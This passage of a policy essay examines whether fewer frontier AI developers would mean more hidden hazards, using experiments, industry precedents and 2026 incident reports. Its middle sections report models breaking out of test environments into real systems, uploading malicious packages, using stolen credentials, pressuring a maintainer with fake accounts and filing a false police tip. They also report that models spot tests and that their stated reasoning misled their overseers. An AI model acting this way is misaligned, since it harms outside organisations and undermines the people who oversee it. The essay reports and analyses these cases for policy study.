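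Competition lowered prices and maximized the number of sales, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient. Buyers could compare sellers' prices but not the quality of their treatment, so sellers had little reason to compete on anything but price. This suggests that adding rivals does little to reduce a hazard that customers can't detect, unless somebody can make the seller pay for the harm.

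The rules of the experiment also guaranteed liability, whereas a real customer has to prove what caused the injury, which Purdue's patients repeatedly failed to do in court. The result supports making firms pay for harm, but liability would probably achieve less in real courts than it did in the experiment.

### What the games leave out

These experiments vary the number of sellers without varying market power. A single seller in Sheth's or Zhang's game can't raise its price, and a high margin doesn't increase what it gains from hiding bad news, so the games don't test the prediction that high margins make concealment more tempting. Sellers also can't test a rival's product and publish the result, which is how competition brings out the truth in Milgrom and Roberts's model. In the disclosure games, competition works only by letting buyers choose the more open seller.

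Sellers in these experiments also face no chance of exposure and no penalty for hiding a hazard. Real firms should therefore disclose more than these sellers did, at least where regulators and courts are effective. But buyers in the games know that the seller has evidence, which encourages disclosure. Drivers of the Chevrolet Cobalt, by contrast, had no reason to think that General Motors knew of a problem with their airbags.

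These experiments don't capture long-run reputation. Sheth matched buyers with new sellers in every round so that nobody could build a reputation. Dulleck and colleagues did allow reputations, but a laboratory session can't reproduce decades of trust in a brand such as Tylenol. The stakes are also small. Sheth's participants earned an average of £12 for about 70 minutes.

Each seller is one person, so there are no employees who might speak out or lose their jobs for doing so. There are also no departments that fail to share what they know, so any seller who stays silent does so deliberately. This makes concealment easy to measure, but the results provide no evidence about delays like the one at General Motors before 2012.

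Finally, none of the disclosure games includes a bystander who could be harmed, so none could reveal the kind of leniency that New York's garages showed to polluting cars. The games also set each seller's quality independently, so admitting a fault never casts doubt on a rival's product. Zhang suggests a next experiment in which sellers know more than buyers about the benefits of not buying, which would come closer to a shared hazard. Milgrom and Roberts predicted that cigarette companies would keep quiet about the benefits of not smoking.

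## How frontier AI developers have reported bad news

Unlike researchers running laboratory games, outsiders can't be sure which frontier AI developers are hiding something. The developers' record consists of a few recent cases, most of which the companies or government officials chose to report.

### Whether AI developers have market power

In late 2026, Anthropic (the Claude models), OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) make the strongest publicly released models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. The three leaders form an oligopoly, but they may compete too hard for any of them to have much market power.

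OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in November. A company with market power can still lose money, because training models can cost more than it earns from queries, even at high margins.

Falling prices are better evidence of competition. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 this year would cost about $77 next year. But part of the drop could come from cheaper computing rather than thinner profit margins. The estimate is also a poor guide to what customers pay if they always want the newest model.

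Some customers do have alternatives. In November the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor had adopted Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to customise. They warned that removing these models later would take years. This suggests a business can choose freely at first but later face the switching costs Klemperer describes.

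The frontier AI market looks more like an oligopoly with fierce rivalry than a market with a dominant incumbent. Each leader may have some market power while its latest model is ahead, and more over businesses that have built their work around that model. Measuring this power would require figures for price and marginal cost.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that within a day of starting to review 141,006 test runs, its staff had found three incidents in which Claude models broke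 into the real systems of outside organisations.

All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the tests. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used stolen credentials to get into a security company's infrastructure.

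Anthropic notified Irregular and contacted the three organisations on 27 July, three days after finding the incidents, and told the public on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins. The public might never have heard of them if Anthropic had kept quiet, so this is the strongest example of voluntary disclosure by an AI developer. However, the earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's transcripts for about three months before Anthropic found it.

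Like car recalls, these announcements came close together. A carmaker may hold back a recall until a rival has gone first, but Anthropic's self-reported dates suggest that OpenAI's news prompted it to investigate.

Anthropic's first explanation was too favourable to its models. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as its developer intends). It relied on the models' written reasoning, which usually treated the targets as part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgement on 9 September, after its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the targets were real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, and said it should not have based such strong claims on what Claude said it believed.

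An early, reassuring account can mislead the public even if every fact in it is true. In this case, the company corrected itself within six weeks. It also gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to its transcripts and let its staff share confidential information with METR's investigators.

The September report added a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's internal search in July had missed it, and the company came across the transcripts in August while assembling material for an outside investigation by METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

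### The false police tip

A month later, on 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The report describes milder cases, in which models used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got round a fee or access token to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to, and it called the real-world impact minimal.

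One of the organisations was publicly identified as the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the message marked as spam and that it never reached their investigators.

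Anthropic told the police about the false homicide tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the event and two days before Anthropic published its report. The police had not known about the event, and The Business Times reported that they called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

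How much Anthropic is to blame depends on when its staff found the tip. If they found it in October, the company monitored its models poorly but reported the tip promptly. If they found it in July, the company withheld it from the police for more than two months. Either way, the police were unlikely to trace a spam message to an AI company by themselves, so the public knows about it because Anthropic reported it.

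### The British test

In July the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people. Its researchers had left the internet connected and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do. In the most serious case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no real-world harm.

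The institute published its first report on 4 August. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute was also reporting its own lapse, since its staff had set up the test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

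Anthropic responded mildly at first, saying in a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable models safely. It responded more fully in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October alongside AISI's own analysis. There, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and that these actions had affected real people and organisations.

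Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulations for the institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in other companies' models. A rival that publicised the hazard would therefore invite questions about its own models.

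This case is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would have reported the behaviour unprompted, because the institute could publish the evidence it had. It does show that a public body with its own access to a model can expose a hazard without waiting for the developer. In the Vioxx case, by contrast, the FDA had to rely heavily on Merck's analysis of its trials.

### OpenAI's agent in Australia

OpenAI was slower to report a more serious breach. During an internal exercise on 18 June, one of its agents (a model that carries out tasks by itself) was researching public spending on medicines when it got into a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) gives the date. The portal held private information connected with Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, but the agents did not reach individuals'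 medical records, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026).

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 23 September and said that officials had not heard of it until almost three months after it happened. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and acknowledged that it should have done more to notify the government in the days after it discovered the breaches.

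OpenAI's admission that it knew about the Australian breach and was slow to say so makes this the clearest delay among the AI cases. Anthropic says it contacted the victims of the break-ins it reported in July three days after finding them, though it had not yet managed to reach one of the three. OpenAI has not admitted that anyone wanted to keep the breach quiet. Proving that would require internal records like those showing that General Motors staff kept the ignition switch out of the formal recall process.

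In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, and on 2 October it revealed a breach of another Australian agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how Transluce, an outside research group, found that the company's agents had looked for security flaws in data providers' websites while doing routine tasks.

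### What staff are free to say

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

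Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it ought to know. Resolving the dispute requires knowing what the three researchers told METR and whether METR was entitled to know it. Even if the researchers are right, the dismissals would show that people who might reveal a hazard face pressure, not that OpenAI hid one. But colleagues who can't tell which conversations are allowed may stop having them, whatever the company intended.

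In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that he had not known about the threat to people's shares and that the company had never carried it out. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from them.

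That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and said it would not enforce them. California has since barred large AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities.

OpenAI's 2024 contract terms are the clearest case of secrecy in the AI record, but the company was hiding the contract itself, and nobody has shown that the contract concealed a particular hazard. Such terms make exposure less likely, as confidential settlements do. It is impossible to say how many warnings they prevented.

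### System cards and transparency scores

The main regular source on a model's dangers is its system card, in which the developer reports tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic publishes one with each model release and a broader risk report every three to six months. In 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before it published the model's card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. When a card comes late, customers start relying on the model before they can read about its risks.

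A system card published on time can still miss the worst hazards. The break-ins that Anthropic reported in July happened in the kind of tests it regularly runs before a release, yet its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment that severe. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so developers may fail to detect dangerous capabilities before release. It also counts 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which explain how a developer plans to manage risks. Most such measures are voluntary.

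The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they publish about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM, which doesn't compete at the frontier, scored 95, and Elon Musk's xAI scored 14. The 2025 edition used new indicators and covered some companies for the first time, so part of the fall may come from these changes. A company could score well and still leave out its most alarming test result, just as Merck could have published a great deal about Vioxx without the Alzheimer's mortality analysis.

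Outsiders know least about the models that developers use internally to write code, run experiments or generate training data. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found no standard procedure for reporting on these models. Rules in California and the European Union require some reporting but don't specify what developers should disclose.

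The companies have published scattered facts about how they use their own models in AI development. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding tool, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of Codex models. Anthropic has said that staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's development. Charnock and colleagues want developers to answer more probing questions, such as how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

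Charnock and colleagues also explain why developers might prefer not to answer. The information could reveal research plans to competitors or push them to go faster. Admitting that models work with little supervision could attract regulators. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to trusted outsiders, but concede that regulators might still object to what they learn. That risk is greatest for a developer with poor safeguards.

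Outside access can work. With access that Anthropic had to grant, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Concealment, delay and disclosure so far

The table covers the cases with a clear sequence of events.

| Case | When it happened | When those affected heard | When the public heard | Who brought it out | What it shows |
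|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests | From April 2026 | From 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic | Disclosure, after late detection |
| Fourth break-in during Anthropic's tests | January 2026 | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic | Disclosure, after late detection |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic | Disclosure, after a delay |
| Attack on a software project in a British test | July 2026 | By early August | 4 August | UK AI Security Institute | Disclosure by the tester |
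| Breach of an Australian portal | 18 June 2026 | Almost three months later | 23 September | Australian government | Delay by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Before May 2024 | When staff left | May 2024 | Vox | Concealment of contract terms |

The dismissals can't be placed in any of these categories while the two sides disagree about the reason for them. No case here shows that a frontier developer knew of a serious hazard in its product and deliberately hid it, as records show General Motors and the cigarette companies did. No rival developer exposed the problem in any of these cases, although OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to examine its own tests.

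None of this shows how often developers conceal hazards, because nobody can count the hidden cases. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will also find more incidents to report than one that searches none, so the most open developer may have the longest list. Victims can't be relied on to report the hidden cases. The Philadelphia police did not know that an AI model had written to them, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the break-ins.

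## Whether fewer AI developers would mean more concealment

Three companies make the strongest public AI models, and a merger or a failed financing round could leave two. Most research on AI competition is about how the number of developers affects the speed of development and spending on safety, so the argument about concealment has to rely on evidence from other industries.

### The case on each side

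If one company made all the frontier models, no competitor would have both the expertise to find its models' flaws and a reason to publish them. A safety researcher who fell out with the company could not do the same work elsewhere. Outside evaluators would have to stay on good terms with it or lose access to every frontier model. Customers who heard of a hazard would have no other frontier model to switch to, so even exposure might do the company little harm. Both the chance of exposure and the penalty in the hiding rule would fall.

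Having fewer developers might instead reduce concealment by easing the pressure to release first. A developer that expects a rival to launch next week has a reason to skip a test or leave an awkward result out of the system card. A developer without close rivals can wait, and it has more of the industry's future profit to lose if an accident turns the public against AI. A government could also station inspectors in one company more easily than in twenty.

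The number of developers also matters if a single hidden danger is enough to cause a disaster. If three developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of hiding a dangerous test result, the chance that at least one does so is 27 percent. With ten developers, it is 65 percent. Ten developers would have the same 27 percent chance only if each had about a 3 percent chance of hiding a result.

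Going from three developers to one also differs from going from ten to three, because it leaves no rival, no alternative supplier and no other employer in the field.

### What rivals can find

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) reported that both companies had relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API and compared them with four of its own models.

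The Claude models were the best at following an operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. In one test, though, the gap with o3 closed after OpenAI allowed for its automatic grader's mistakes. On questions designed to catch invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). None of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

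The exercise shows that rivals can find one another's flaws and will sometimes publish them. It is weak evidence that they would do so against each other's wishes, because both companies had agreed to it and both had mixed results. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time the findings appeared. The tests covered only public models, not those that developers use internally.

A developer can also cut off a competitor's access to its tools. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic had barred OpenAI earlier that August for allegedly breaking Anthropic's terms by letting programmers use Claude while building new GPT models.

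Having fewer rivals means fewer possible testers, but each can have a stronger motive to test. Suppose a developer exposes a flaw in a competitor's model and 20 percent of the competitor's customers leave. If all developers are the same size and the others share these customers equally, the exposer's customer base grows by 20 percent in an industry of two firms, 10 percent with three and about 2 percent with ten. A developer with only one rival might therefore have the strongest motive to look for flaws in its rival's model.

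That gain shrinks if the news also frightens the exposer's own customers. With three firms, exposing the flaw is no longer profitable once more than 10 percent of those customers give up on AI altogether. A flaw in one company's safeguards against misuse is probably specific to that company, since the 2025 tests found clear differences between models. Unauthorised hacking looks more like a shared hazard. By August 2026 every major AI lab had reported cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so a developer that criticised a rival over them would invite questions about its own models.

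### Protecting the industry's reputation

A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to limit disclosure, as it did in the nuclear industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other nuclear plant owners pressed for a settlement to avoid further public backlash, and the case ended abruptly out of court.

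But the same fear led the companies to police one another. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and gives their operators report cards. A plant owner must belong to it to buy insurance from the industry's mutual insurer. In one case the institute got a company's senior executives dismissed by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout considers this one of the most effective cases of industry self-regulation, but stresses that the regulator's power to revoke licences supported it.

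Trout wants the government to require a similar insurance scheme for AI developers. He works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the research. Still, his account suggests that a few firms with a shared reputation can either conceal bad news or force its disclosure, and that an outside authority makes disclosure more likely.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, a joint body of AI companies, agreed in 2025 to share some safety information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the public knows very little about how this sharing works. He argues that fear of antitrust action may deter developers from testing each other's models or telling each other about incidents, even if the fear is unfounded. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on the antitrust question in 2024.

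Clearer rules would help, but regulators have reason to be careful. The cigarette companies also did joint research and met regularly, and they used both to keep the public in doubt. An exemption would be safer if it covered only safety findings that the companies also publish or give to a regulator.

### Staff

Of the five groups that might expose a developer, staff probably see the evidence first. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed more corporate frauds than any other group, and that most of those who gave their names said they had suffered for it. The first finding fits AI well, because much of the evidence is in internal transcripts that few outsiders can read.

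The effect of having few employers is harder to judge. Companies now compete hard for AI researchers, and Felstead cites a report that Meta hired one from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million. A well-known researcher who spoke out might find another job quickly, but someone with less valuable skills, or a reputation for talking to outsiders, could already have trouble. If only one developer remained, even the well-known researcher would have nowhere else to work on frontier models. The later careers of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October will provide some evidence.

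In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up. This shows that staff can speak out in large numbers, but it is a poor test of dissent because leaders of the main American AI companies soon came out in favour of slowing development too. A researcher who reveals a particular bad result does not have that kind of support from company leaders.

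### Evaluators, regulators and users

Outside evaluators can find what a developer has missed or left out. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safeguards, and that the testers found weaknesses the companies then fixed. But evaluators depend on developers for access, unlike a crash investigator who has the wrecked car. When METR reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied on evidence from the company. The report and METR's review both went through several revisions as a result of the review process. METR judged that Anthropic's cuts to the public version were justified on balance.

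The closest earlier finding concerns auditors, who were more likely to lose a client if they exposed its fraud. Losing one developer as a client would hurt an AI evaluator more if there were three developers than if there were thirty. But auditors exposed a much larger share of frauds after a new professional standard gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. A legal right of access might likewise help AI evaluators expose a larger share of concealed hazards, however few developers there are.

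A handful of developers would be easier for regulators to watch, but the earlier cases suggest that regulators are limited more by what they know than by how many firms they oversee. US car-safety officials dealt with only a few large carmakers and still missed the ignition switch defect, even though they had the crash reports. The UK AI Security Institute did better with Mythos 5 because it ran the model itself. A sole developer could also become too important to punish, much as the FDA exempted one of Ranbaxy's drugs from its import ban to avoid a shortage.

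Users are the weakest check on concealment. They can see when a chatbot makes things up and compare it with another company's. Trout thinks business customers find it much harder to foresee the effects of a system they use widely. The victims of the 2026 break-ins whom Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. With fewer developers, each model would have more users, so a rare fault would show up sooner, but people can complain only about harms they can trace to the model.

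Open-weight models are the exception, because researchers can study them without the developer's permission. The Center for AI Safety reported in August 2026 that the best of these models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months in 2025. Developers often release open-weight models with less safety testing, so outsiders may discover hazards that the developer never looked for.

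### Racing and hidden progress

Recent economic models support the claim that developers race harder when there are more of them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs competing for a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever finishes first, while a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. Each lab therefore bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. The more labs there are, the more a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it.

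| Number of labs | Reduction in total hazard a lab requires for a month's delay (percentage points) | Share of computing power spent on making models more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0 | 11% | 53% |
| Three | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Four | 10.6 | 95% | 81% |

Only the direction of these figures means much, because Gan chose the 75 percent risk and the 50 percent research share for three labs as illustrative assumptions and derived the other rows from them. For this table, Gan also assumed that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each extra lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that splitting an industry's resources among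 more firms shifts them from safety to speed, and that consolidation can help in some settings.

None of these models includes a firm that hides a test result. Racing could plausibly lead firms to conceal problems, and Ranbaxy, which faked data to get its applications in first, is an example. But having fewer American developers would not necessarily end the race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that US labs and policymakers fear losing the lead to China if they slow down alone.

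Concealment can also make a race worse. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm may hold back as long as the other does, and race once it sees the other racing. But a firm that develops models internally can build a lead before its rival notices and reacts.

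Suppose safety research advances at half the top speed of AI development. A year at top speed multiplies a firm's profit by about 1.65, and a rival's year at top speed cuts it by a third. Firms discount future profits at 20 percent a year, and the risk of disaster is 6 percent a year whenever capability is ahead of safety. If two firms both hold back, each can expect future profits worth about 6.7 times its current annual profit. A firm that raced would expect only about 6.3 times if its rival noticed at once, so neither races. If the rival needs more than about four months to notice, racing is more profitable and the firms stop holding back. When the risk of disaster is 8 percent a year, firms hold back as long as rivals notice within about a year.

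The firms in this model hide their progress rather than a hazard, since both know how dangerous the technology is. The model has only two firms, so it can't show what a third would change. But it gives developers a selfish reason to let in evaluators such as METR, because if each can see what the other is building, neither has to race for fear that the other is secretly racing.

### What developers must report

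Three sets of rules require developers to report some hazards. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties, and its code of practice for general-purpose AI describes one way to meet them. Companies that decline to sign the code, as Meta did, must still meet the duties.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
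|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers, on similar thresholds | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
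| Protection for staff who report | Bars retaliation against safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, and requires an anonymous internal channel | The state's general whistleblower law | The EU's general whistleblower law, plus a promise in the code not to retaliate |

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Charnock and colleagues note that it requires these developers to send the state a quarterly summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use. The EU code calls for developers to describe how they have used the model, including to develop other models.

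These duties leave large gaps. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most of its categories of reportable incident require death, injury or harm on that scale, though one covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls. The break-ins that Anthropic reported in July hurt nobody, so the law probably did not require it to report them. Incident reports go to a state office and are exempt from public-records requests, so the public may see only anonymised summaries.

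The American fines are tiny next to the revenue of OpenAI, which takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes at its third-quarter rate. Under the hiding rule, with a 30 percent chance of exposure, a $1 million penalty deters a company from hiding a hazard only if disclosure would cost it less than about $430,000. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the largest European fine would be $1.2 billion, which would deter hiding if disclosure cost less than about $514 million. Lost trust and lawsuits would add to the penalty in both places.

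Congress has not yet passed a law of its own. Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

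The companies have also made voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord sets no penalties, and the companies don't have to publish the audits.

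### Duties and the number of firms

Car recalls provide the best evidence that a legal duty can change what firms reveal. Carmakers repeated their foreign recalls far more often in Taiwan, where the law required it, than in China. Taiwan and China differ in other ways, but the gap was large for firms that already knew about the defects. Studies of competition found smaller effects, in both directions.

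The recall rules worked on hazards that firms had already announced somewhere else. A duty to report does much less for a hazard that nobody outside the company knows about, as the long delay at General Motors shows. The duty may even discourage companies from looking for hazards. Anthropic found most of its break-ins by searching its own records, and a developer that never searched would have faced no deadline to report them.

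For AI, a duty to let outsiders test models and read internal records would probably matter more than a deadline for reporting incidents. It would also matter more than having four developers instead of three, because outsiders could find hazards that all the developers shared and hazards in unreleased models.

The number of firms could still affect whether such duties survive. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already under consideration. A single dominant developer might have more influence over its own rules, and might have no competitor with a reason to tell lawmakers what those rules left out.
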